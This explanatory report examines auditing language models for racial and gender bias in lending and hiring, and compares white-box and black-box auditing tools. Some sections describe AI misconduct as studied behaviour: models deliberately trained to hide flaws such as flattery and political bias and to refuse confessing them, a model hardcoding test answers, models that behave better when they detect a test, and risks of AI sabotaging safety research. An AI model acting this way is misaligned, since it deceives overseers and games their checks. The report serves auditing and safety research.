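| Check for hidden assumptions | 7.2 | −2.7 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
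| Long statement of fairness principles | 11.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.2 |

The edit nearly eliminated the racial gap, which is stronger evidence than the effect of a large push because the gap already existed on realistic inputs. The gender results were less consistent. The average gap over the four instructions fell from 2.6 points to 0.7, but partly because a 5.4-point gap in favour of women on one instruction offset a 3.2-point gap in favour of men on another.

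The edit also raised Gemma-3-12B's overall recommendation rate. The model went from recommending about 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates to about 67% of each. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that alone wouldn't raise both groups above the higher original rate. The model's score on a general knowledge test also fell, from 73.2% to 69.5%. The result was cleaner for Mistral Small 24B, whose average racial gap of nearly 12 points almost disappeared while its test score fell by only 0.1 points. The researchers don't report the effect of the same edit along unrelated directions, so some of the improvement could come from a general disturbance to the model.

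The researchers also removed the names and added membership of a college's alumni group. Gemma-3-12B's interview rate was 5 to 10 points higher for two historically Black colleges than for two predominantly White ones. After the edit, the rate was 0.5 to 4.5 points higher for the predominantly White colleges. The edit therefore affected a cue that the researchers hadn't used to find the directions, although it overcorrected noticeably in one case.

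In the mortgage study, a push towards "Black" produced denials, while in hiring, Gemma-3-12B favoured Black candidates when given realistic details. Both results can be right because the tasks differ, but anyone using the mortgage result to predict which group the model would favour in hiring would have been wrong.

Output tests of language models in mortgage lending don't always find equal treatment. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Price and colleagues, 2026) combined real loan data with randomly varied race and credit scores. Its abstract, reprinted in Public Citizen's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, reports that several generations of models from three leading firms recommended denying Black applicants more often and charging them higher interest rates. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions eliminated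 the approval gap.

The layout of a test also affects how much bias it finds. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models divide $10,000 among people asking for financial help. When the requests differed only in the names, the models mostly split the money equally, and the racial gap was $36. When the requests also described different situations, which disguised the test, the gap was $121, about 5% of an average share among four people. Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's requests on five newer models, using ratings and rankings instead of dollar amounts. Both racial differences were in the same direction as Lukk's, but neither was statistically significant. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the biggest one Lukk reported, but their test wasn't sensitive enough to do so in lending and medical triage.

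An auditor can find all of these gaps without access to a model's internals. If a model might treat groups equally only under artificial conditions, the most direct response is to test it under realistic ones.

### Do race directions carry over to other tasks?

Internal measurements would be more useful if a race direction found in one setting still worked in another. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested this on two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B. The models made college admissions and hiring decisions about invented applicants whose names suggested they were Asian, Black, Latino or White. Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with White-associated names and about 50% of those with Black-associated names.

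The researchers used distributed alignment search to find directions that reproduce the effect of changing the name. In Gemma, they kept 500 of the 2,048 dimensions as a "race subspace". They then replaced each applicant's values in that subspace with the average over all races.

Their bias score takes the standard deviation of the model's four decisions on the same qualifications, one for each race, then averages over applicants and multiplies by 100. It is 0 if race never changes a decision, and 50 if every applicant would be accepted under two races and rejected under the other two. These are the results of applying a subspace learned from admissions to Gemma in four settings:

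| Setting | Bias score before | Bias score after | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original format | 13.5 | 5.8 | +5.0 |
| Hiring | 7.3 | 2.7 | +4.3 |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 | 3.1 | −37.2 |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 | 4.8 | +20.5 |

The subspace carried over well to hiring. With a bulleted list, the score fell mainly because the model rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated the applicant's race, replacing the entire activation with an average (5.1) worked about as well as using the race subspace. Oddly, a subspace learned from bulleted lists did reduce the bias in ordinary text, from 10.9 to 6.4, with little change in the acceptance rate.

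LLaMA's results were worse. Even with a subspace learned from hiring, averaging raised the bias score for hiring from 26.8 to 37.8. The acceptance rate for White-associated names rose from 50% to 84.5%, while the rate for Asian-associated names fell from 83% to about 20%. No subspace learned in one setting was useful in another for this model.

A subspace that fills a quarter of the activation probably contains much besides race, especially since it was trained for its effect on decisions. Karvonen and Marks calculated one direction per concept at each layer from averages, and those directions carried over from synthetic scenarios to real résumés. Their models were also larger, so it isn't clear which difference mattered more.

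An auditor would be wise to find the direction again using the bank's own prompt and applications. If reformatting a profile as a list is enough to make a race subspace stop working, a hidden dependence measured under today's prompt may also be of little use for predicting how the model will behave under next year's.

### Is a hidden dependence a fault?

The case for reporting a hidden dependence is that the way a model is used changes. Banks rewrite their instructions, add documents and train models further on their own records. If a model treats groups equally only because later processing cancels an earlier difference, any of these changes could stop the cancelling. Gemma-3-12B's hiring results show that equal treatment can disappear when a prompt becomes more realistic, but they don't show that cancelling had produced the equal treatment.

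Safety training may also teach models to avoid bias mainly when a prompt looks like a bias test. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) measures how often models give stereotyped answers, where a score of about 0.5 is neutral. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on one question-answering task, well on the counter-stereotyped side. Across models with safety training, stereotypes persisted on tasks that looked less like bias tests. Auditors therefore have reason to distrust a pass on a familiar test, but they can respond with less familiar tests as well as tests of the model's internals.

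Internal differences have a more direct effect when other software uses the model's activations. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) describes models whose internal representations of florists, nurses and preschool teachers leaned female, though the models often answered "male" when forced to choose. Developers reuse representations like these for image search, ranking and automated screening. A lender that fed a language model's activations into a separate credit model would bypass whatever keeps the written answers fair.

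The argument against calling a hidden dependence discriminatory is based on its effect on applicants. A loan officer who knows the stereotypes about a group but never acts on them hasn't treated anyone unfairly. Similarly, if no realistic application triggers a model's hidden dependence, no applicant is worse off because of it, so a law about outcomes would have nothing to correct.

Steering and retraining are also too powerful to show whether a model is biased. If a model can distinguish between two groups of names, a developer can almost always train it to reject one group. If being trainable in this way counted as bias, almost every capable language model would count as biased.

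Removing information about race can do harm. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) uses the words "black" and "white", which can refer to colours or races, to study how safety training changes a model's associations. It concludes that training a model to be less aware of race can increase implicit bias, because the model becomes less able to recognise when race is relevant. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should remove such information, since it may serve legitimate purposes.

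Both sides can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a hidden dependence predicts unequal treatment later. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) studied an older version of this question in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They compared bias in word embeddings with bias in the tasks that used them, across hundreds of trained models. They found no reliable correlation and urged researchers to measure bias in the tasks. Later results are mixed, according to *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025). Some studies of models after further training found weak links, while some studies that used prompting found stronger ones. Most of that work didn't involve structured decisions like loans.

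For now, an auditor who finds a hidden dependence could ask the bank to repeat its matched-pair tests whenever the prompt or the model changes.

### An experiment that could settle the disagreement

A better test would check whether the internal measurement predicts anything:

1. Collect models that all pass the same matched-pair loan test under the bank's current prompt.
2. In each model, measure how much a push the size of the ordinary difference between groups changes the logit gap, and compare it with pushes of equal length along unrelated directions. Record the results before going further.
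3. Change the conditions as a bank might, by adding longer documents, rewriting the lending instructions or training the models further on past loans.
4. Repeat the matched-pair test and check whether the internal measurement predicted which models would develop a gap, and which group it would favour.

The measurement should also predict later gaps better than a simpler measure that needs no access to activations, the difference in the logit gap between matched applications in the original test. If it does, hidden dependence is a useful warning; otherwise, the case for treating it as a risk becomes much weaker. If the true correlation between the measurement and the later gap is 0.5, the experiment would need about 30 models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Where a gap does appear, removing the original direction should close it, while removing unrelated directions should not.

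Karvonen and Marks used gradients to find sparse-autoencoder features that affected a model's choice between "yes" and "no" under simple prompts. Models with more race- and gender-related features among the most influential ones seemed to show larger biases under realistic prompts. But they had only a few models and many ways to run the analysis, and they warn that the pattern could come from selective choices. When they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail, the results were inconsistent.

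## Do white-box tools tell auditors more than questioning the model does?

Since the 2024 argument over access, several research groups have compared auditors with and without internal tools. They plant a flaw in a model, give an auditor some tools and count how often the auditor finds the flaw. Researchers call a model with a planted flaw a model organism, a term borrowed from biology. In a 2025 auditing game, three of four human teams found the hidden objective. People can't repeat a game once they know the answer, so later studies use AI agents as auditors.

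### Searching for a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only with certain topics or users. For example, one model slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

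Each behaviour has four versions, because the researchers planted it in two ways and hid it in two ways. They trained some models on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour, and others on 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers then trained them not to confess. Half learned by imitating evasive answers, and the other half by a method called KTO, which also penalises confessions.

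The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

With plain chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three other black-box tools let it control the exact text the model continues. It could write the opening words of the model's answer, make the model write the user's next message, or drop the chat format and have the model continue raw text. By themselves, these tools did no better than plain chat, with success rates between 34.5% and 35.0%. When a second language model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time for these tools, success rose to 51.6% for opening words, 53.2% for user messages and 58.0% for raw text.

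The agent also tried five white-box tools, each alongside plain chat. Three read the model's activations: the logit lens, a sparse autoencoder and an activation oracle. The other two steered the model, either towards honesty or towards the activations it has when its answer opens with a confession. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the behaviour was planted | How the model learned not to confess | Change from plain chat, average of five white-box tools |
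|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Imitation | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

Over all 56 models, these changes nearly cancel out. But the average includes honesty steering, which cut success to 22.3%, so the other four tools must have averaged about 3 points above plain chat. Even in the most favourable group, the two best white-box tools, activation oracles and confession steering, each beat plain chat on only 8 of the 14 behaviours.

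The black-box tools had the advantage of being more flexible, which has little to do with access to the model's activations. The three readouts always covered the same 50 general questions, so the agent couldn't use them to examine what the model computes while discussing, say, a bill to regulate AI. The prompt-writing tools produced new scenarios on every call and accepted hints from the agent. A readout with the same flexibility might have done better. The experiment is a useful comparison of these particular tools, but it doesn't isolate the value of seeing activations.

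The best black-box result also depends partly on how the researchers trained the models. Continuing raw text worked in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, probably because it prompts a model to produce more text like those documents. On models trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. Tools like raw-text continuation also require control over the formatting around each message, so an auditor with only a chat window can't use them.

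### Why good evidence may not help

Some of the tools produced relevant evidence that the agent then failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

The agent never used raw-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the model's opening words, it tended to choose words the model would probably have produced anyway, which revealed nothing.

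A tool can also waste the agent's time. Under honesty steering, models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated them. Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in risky scenarios, had a similar effect. Agents that read the summaries probed the model about a third as often as agents with plain chat, and half of them used those probes to pursue ideas from the summaries. Their overall success rate was 30.9%.

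Even relevant evidence may not lead the agent to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, which is about as good a clue as could be expected. But the agent asked generic coding questions and never checked for the cheating.

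Sometimes a clue from a white-box tool was enough for the agent to succeed. With a document-trained model that opposes AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using plain chat and in 8 using the sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. The agent succeeded in 14 runs using the activation oracle, but in 15 using each of two of the black-box tools with generated prompts.

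A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 would presumably waste less of this evidence, and much more capable ones exist as of late 2026. But a more capable agent would also ask better questions in plain chat, so it isn't obvious whether white-box tools or chat would benefit more.

### Hidden rules and false explanations

A white-box tool that uncovers a model's rule adds nothing if auditors could have learned the rule by asking the model. Researchers may credit a result to reading the model's internals when better questioning would have produced the same answer, a problem Zhong and colleagues call the elicitation confounder.

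They also prove a limit on how much a tool can add. Suppose an auditor has some of the model's past decisions and its own explanation, and wants to predict its decision on a new case. Let I be the information that the tool's output adds about that decision, beyond what the auditor already has. Then, for the best possible predictor,

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

If the tool only repeats what the decisions and explanation already reveal, I and the gain are both zero. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries about 0.69 units of information when both answers are equally likely. A tool that adds 0.02 units, about 3% of that, can raise accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. Real predictors are less accurate than the best possible one, so a tool can also help them by presenting the same information more clearly.

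To control for the confounder, Zhong and colleagues varied how their models explained their hidden yes-or-no rules. They trained 720 models from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, each with a rule that used one to four of ten fields, such as a car's price. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third to give a false explanation based on other fields, and a third learned no explanation. The auditor saw ten randomly chosen cases with the model's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool. GPT-5.1 then wrote down a rule, and GPT-4.1 used it to predict the model's decisions on 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage it predicted correctly.

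| What the auditor had besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

When the explanation was true, asking the model for it worked best. When it was false or missing, only the two gradient-based methods reliably helped, by roughly 3 to 5 points. Circuit tracing, which maps how a model's internal features influence one another, was no better than the logit lens.

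The likely reason is again that, in these models, gradients mostly track the decision while the other readouts mostly track the input. Across all ten fields, gradient scores ranked a field included in the rule above one not included at least 79% of the time, while sparse-autoencoder scores did no better than chance.

The accuracy gains look less impressive when compared with the results of a simple computer program. The program saw only the ten decisions, but it knew that the rule was a decision tree, and it took a vote among trees that fitted those decisions. Its accuracy was 77.1% on models without explanations and 78.5% on models with false ones. The second figure is almost as high as relevance patching's, although the program had no internal access. So part of the gradient methods' gains for GPT-5.1 could have come from better reasoning about the same ten cases.

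Relevance patching had a clearer lead at identifying which fields mattered. Zhong and colleagues scored this with F1, which penalises both missed fields and wrongly named ones. On models without explanations, F1 was 61.6% for the ten decisions alone, 68.0% for the program and 78.4% for relevance patching. F1 improved much more than accuracy because an auditor may learn that price matters without learning the price at which the decision changes. For an auditor who wants to know whether gender affects a loan, identifying the fields is more relevant than finding such thresholds.

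However, the limit of ten cases is artificial. With only three cases, relevance patching led by about 10 points, and the lead shrank as the number of cases grew. The auditor in the experiment also couldn't choose the cases, whereas a bank's auditor can edit applications and see how the score changes.

Zhong and colleagues also let an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve on these results. After 78 experiments, it had raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points over relevance patching, mostly by combining existing signals and checking candidate rules more carefully.

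### Behaviour that nobody planted

*Would this change your answer?* compares tools on mistakes and oddities that models already had. Its researchers built CHIVE, a system that samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour in the responses, then edits the prompt in different ways to find the cause.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma's responses gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 cases. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error, so the original names had apparently caused most of the errors.

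The researchers turned such experiments into 1,294 test questions about whether a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour in Gemma by at least 30 percentage points. They kept the answers clear by using only edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points or by no more than 15. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that the answer was "yes". It ranked a question whose answer was "yes" above one whose answer was "no" 81.4% of the time.

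The figure was 81.0% with an activation oracle, 81.2% with a sparse autoencoder, and 80.8% with a natural-language autoencoder. None of the tools helped when the researchers studied Qwen3-8B or used GPT-5.5 as the predictor. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with the natural-language autoencoder, falling from 79.3% to 65.4%. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings but found no improvement.

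The tools did change the predictions, but made them worse about as often as they improved them. In one conversation, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming anyone. Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name that appeared only as a default setting for an unrelated tool. The natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as listing famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the default didn't matter, but changing it stopped the behaviour.

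That description probably wasn't pure invention, since xqc is a famous streamer, but it didn't identify where the name had come from. The descriptions usually mentioned both the thing an edit would change and the behaviour in question, but almost never connected them. Among 479 questions where the edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions the predictor read explicitly stated the cause in only 3, or 0.6%. Reading the descriptions at every token, instead of only the tokens the predictor had selected, raised this to 1.2%. Vaguer clues were common but added almost nothing to what the conversation already showed.

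One defence of these tools is that they suggest explanations for an auditor to test, but those explanations are less valuable if an assistant can produce them without the tool. The researchers examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested an explanation, including the couplet where Claude planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour without its cause. The models' first three guesses included the right cause in at least 6 of 10 attempts. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier, and the test covered only four cases.

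The predictor could read activations but not change them, because the right answers came from interventions. Editing the prompt would have reproduced the experiment that produced those answers, and steering or patching would have come close. The result is therefore not evidence against intervention methods. The researchers also did not test gradients, the one kind of tool that helped with the hidden rules.

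The contrast with planted flaws makes sense. If a model has learned to keep a word secret, an oracle can find a concept in its activations that appears nowhere in the conversation, which is suspicious in itself. In the Gemma example, "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations doesn't show that they are the cause.

### Are planted flaws a fair test?

A model organism is useful only if its flaw resembles one that might arise naturally. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting the flaw matters. They trained each of 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it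 about equally often.

The tools still found some versions much more easily than others, and the order of difficulty changed with the quirk and the base model. In one test, the researchers trained new models on the flawed models' answers, a process called distillation. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones. They identified it 5.6% of the time in distilled copies of flawed models that had learned by comparing better and worse answers.

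Another version came from rewriting part of the preference data that developers had used to train the base model, which spread the quirk through ordinary training. Its quirk was often among the hardest to detect with oracles and steering. This method is probably closer to how real flaws arise, so the result suggests that tests using the usual shortcut overstate how well white-box tools work. However, the models had only about a billion weights, and a preference for Italian food is very different from deception.

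The best results in the study generally required comparing the model with a version from before it acquired the quirk. Szablewski and colleagues worry that many real models have no such reference. A bank that has trained an openly available model on its own lending records can use the original model for comparison, so its auditor would be better placed than most.

Training can also damage a model in ways that make the tools look worse. In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined 80 of the models with hidden rules and no trained explanation. The models scored only 86% as well as the original Gemma on ordinary conversation, and their written reasoning had become easy to tell apart from the original's. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method that compares preferred and rejected answers. The logit lens tended to become more useful on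 the models whose general knowledge and conversation recovered most. This is a correlation, but damage to the models may partly explain the logit lens's poor results.

The black-box results have the same weakness. A model that has learned to answer only "yes" or "no" may not give a reason when asked, even if a normal model would, so the comparison is biased against questioning.

A flaw may also be too weak to find. *AuditBench* has a second set of models, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 of them. Only 7 showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen. The main experiment used the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more than unmodified Llama did, so its results may not have this problem. Anyone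 who tests tools on the Qwen set should repeat the check first, so that a tool isn't marked down for missing a behaviour the model barely shows.

### What this means for testing a named dependence

No auditor in these experiments had to measure how strongly an output depends on a factor chosen in advance. The closest experiment is a second part of the study by Wang and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B to have medical biases. One set of models tended to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women, another chose aggressive treatment for young patients, and a third chose low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor knew that a model might be biased but not how. It questioned 163 such models, with or without a white-box tool, and a judge scored its conclusions from 1 to 5.

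Honesty steering, sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens (a refinement of the logit lens) all helped the auditor find the race bias, but that bias was also the easiest to find by questioning. When the models gave the biased answer, their written reasoning mentioned race 79% of the time, compared with 44% for gender and 9% for age. For age, where the auditor most needed help, steering lowered the average score by 0.21. In one case, a steered model wrongly claimed that a patient was taking lithium. The auditor spent a whole investigation on a supposed link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and didn't test the patient's age in any of its three attempts.

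An auditor who had started with age would not have had this trouble. Before including a model, Wang and colleagues checked its answers on questions with and without the relevant kind of patient. For the age bias, a model had to choose the biased answer at least 60% of the time for young patients and at most 30% for others. So every model in the study had already failed a black-box test for the bias the auditor was looking for.

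So the low success rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how the bank's audit would go. Much of the difficulty lay in thinking of the right hypothesis, and the bank's auditor already has one. The experiments also used steering differently. They pushed a model towards honesty and read what it wrote, which can produce false confessions, whereas the 2026 loan audit pushes along a gender direction and measures a probability. That measurement has its own problems, but these experiments don't test them.

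The results for readouts carry over more directly. An auditor can't use an oracle's report that "the applicant is a woman" to distinguish a fair model from a biased one, just as the descriptions of Gemma's activations couldn't be used to identify the cause of its errors. I expect gradients to be more useful, mainly for deciding which of many possible cues to change first.

A direct test would need models that depend on gender in ways the obvious gender swap misses, for example through first names or career gaps. It would also need fair models, because every model in the *AuditBench* and medical experiments had a planted flaw, so a tool that always reported a flaw would have looked perfect. One auditor could then steer along a gender direction while another tried a wide range of text edits, with the same number of runs each. The closest evidence so far is the loan audit's check with graded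 names, which had no competing black-box auditor.

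## Who can run white-box audits, and what do laws and laboratories ask for?

Anyone can download the models used in the steering audit and the mortgage study. Many banks would instead rent a closed model from a company like OpenAI or Anthropic, which keeps the weights on its own servers. An auditor can still run a black-box test on such a model by sending it applications, but a white-box audit needs the model's activations, which the bank can't access. The developer, which isn't the company under audit, would have to agree to provide access.

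A bank that trains an open model on its own lending records can give an auditor full access, so it can be audited more closely than a competitor that rents a closed model, even if the competitor's model is no fairer. This gives banks an incentive to rent closed models.

### Measuring activations without copying the weights

Casper and colleagues describe three kinds of safeguard for developers who want to allow deeper audits without leaking secrets: interfaces that limit what an auditor can extract, secure premises, and legal agreements like those that other industries use for their audits. An interface could support the whole loan audit:

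1. The auditor sends the gendered texts. The developer's server runs the model on them, computes the gender direction and stores it.
2. The auditor sends the loan applications and a list of steering strengths.
3. The server adds each push at the chosen layer, finishes the run and returns the probabilities of "Good" and "Bad".
4. The auditor repeats the test with random and unrelated directions, which the server also stores.

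With 1,000 applications and five strengths, the server sends out only 10,000 probabilities for each direction. The full activations for those applications would be about 39 billion numbers in a mid-sized model. A gradient test produces even less output, because the server can multiply the gradient by the gender direction and return one number per applicant.

The auditor still has to choose a layer, and describing it as "layer 25 of 32" reveals how many layers the model has. The length of a steering vector reveals how many numbers each activation contains. A developer who wants to hide both could let the auditor ask for a layer "78% of the way through" and keep the vector on the server.

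The auditors also need some assurance that the server is running the right model and steering it correctly. Comparing the server's unsteered answers with those from the bank's live system would probably expose a substituted model. To test the steering code, the developer could put an open model behind the same interface, and the auditors could compare the steered results with those from their own copy of that model. Neither check would catch a developer who falsified only the steered results for the closed model. Auditors who work on the developer's premises and can inspect the code as it runs are better protected against that.

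### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Both companies have recently started bringing outside evaluators onto their premises. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI. 春夏冬 (2026), a Japanese news editor, describes the terms in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Six METR employees get company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, information about its models' architecture.

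Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators also work with other companies, and because these details are risky to leak but rarely relevant to assessing risk. It can make exceptions when they are relevant. A white-box sensitivity audit would often need an exception, unless the interface hid the architecture in the ways described above. 春夏冬 doesn't say whether activations or weights are shared, so it isn't clear whether METR could run such an audit.

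In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the terms for the first three in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce sets out its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Several of the terms involve checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

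| Evaluator | What it examines | Stated access to the model | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safeguards | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, normally without the architecture | METR; Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected models and checkpoints, with tools for independent tests | Apollo; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
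| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Outputs from checkpoints, plus training and monitoring records | METR; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | A handful of models, including their unedited written reasoning | Transluce; OpenAI can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models |
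| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Training runs | Model internals | Goodfire will publish findings, but mainly reports to OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire is the only organisation whose stated terms include analysing a model's internals. Its work is also the least like an audit, because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. Apollo's checkpoint access may also let it study activations, since a checkpoint contains the model's weights, but such access can also mean only sending prompts.

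None of these agreements covers lending or discrimination. A bank's auditor who wanted to steer a leading closed model along a gender direction would have to negotiate separate access. For now, the developer's own staff are best placed to run the test.

Critics object mainly to other limits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its six-week pilot isn't comparable to employee-level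 access.

Some evidence indicates that information beyond the model itself changes evaluators' conclusions. METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in October, under older terms that let Anthropic block publication. According to 春夏冬, METR's reviewers saw unpublished examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. They concluded that two routes by which AI could sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public information suggested. The helpful evidence was a record of incidents, which requires outside-the-box access but not access to the model's activations.

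Who pays for an audit also matters, because an audit should be independent. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the audited organisation hires, from third-party auditors, whom it doesn't. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve its staff. Anthropic directly pays another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better but doesn't exist yet.

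### Does a model behave better when it recognises a test?

Laboratories have their own reason to run white-box sensitivity tests, because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A model that behaves well because it detects a test may behave worse in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this ability, called evaluation awareness, among three reasons why testing only the finished model isn't enough.

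One invariance requirement is that a model should behave the same whether or not it represents its situation as a test. To check this, researchers find a direction in the model's activations that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones, push the activations away from the "test" end, and count how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic tried a version of this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to the system card, a report published with the model, misbehaviour increased in some cases after Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested.

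The method has the same weaknesses as the loan audit. For a rise in misbehaviour to be strong evidence that the model's behaviour depends on being tested, pushes of equal length in unrelated directions must leave the rate nearly unchanged.

Suppressing the direction might also remove something else. Test scenarios often feature fictional companies and suspiciously convenient opportunities to misbehave, so the direction could represent "this is fiction" or "this is a trap". A model that no longer detects a trap may behave worse for reasons that have little to do with whether it is being observed. Researchers could check by making the scenarios more realistic and seeing whether the misbehaviour rate rises or falls as the steering results predicted. This is equivalent to using graded names in the loan audit.

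The effect of evaluation awareness is harder to test with black-box methods than the effect of gender on loan decisions. An auditor can change only the first name in a loan application, but making a scenario look real requires changing many details at once. Steering may therefore be more useful for testing evaluation awareness than for testing gender, at least on closed models whose developers already have white-box access.

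### What New York City's law measures

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates automated hiring tools. According to Cen and Alur, its main duties are that an independent auditor must test the tool for bias before its first use and once a year afterwards, and that the employer must publish a summary. Penalties run up to $1,500 per instance.

The city's rules have auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the selection rate for the most selected group. If a tool advances 80 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the women's ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The rules also cover combinations of sex and race, which helps reveal some effects that would cancel out in an overall average.

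An impact ratio measures outcomes for a group of real applicants, while a sensitivity score measures how the tool's output changes when only gender changes. If the women in this pool had less experience than the men, a tool that ignored gender could produce the same ratio of 0.75. A tool that lowered every woman's score could still have a ratio of 1 if the women were better qualified.

An auditor therefore couldn't submit a steering slope in place of the impact ratio. The slope might still help an employer work out why a ratio is low, but a matched-pair test would be a more natural first step. The law also applies only to employment decisions, so it doesn't cover the bank.

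### What European law measures

The European Union's AI Act treats the bank's system separately from the general-purpose model underneath it. It classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, with a narrow exception for detecting fraud. According to Cen and Alur, high-risk systems need continued monitoring and an assessment both before they go on the market and after any substantial modification. Credit-scoring providers normally carry out the assessment themselves.

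The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate.

Once these requirements apply, a provider will have to look for bias in its data and document possible discriminatory effects. The Act states the requirements in general terms and leaves much of the method to technical standards. A bank could probably include an internal sensitivity score in its documentation as supporting evidence. Relying on the score alone would be unwise, since matched-pair results and actual approval rates are more direct evidence of how the system treats real applicants.

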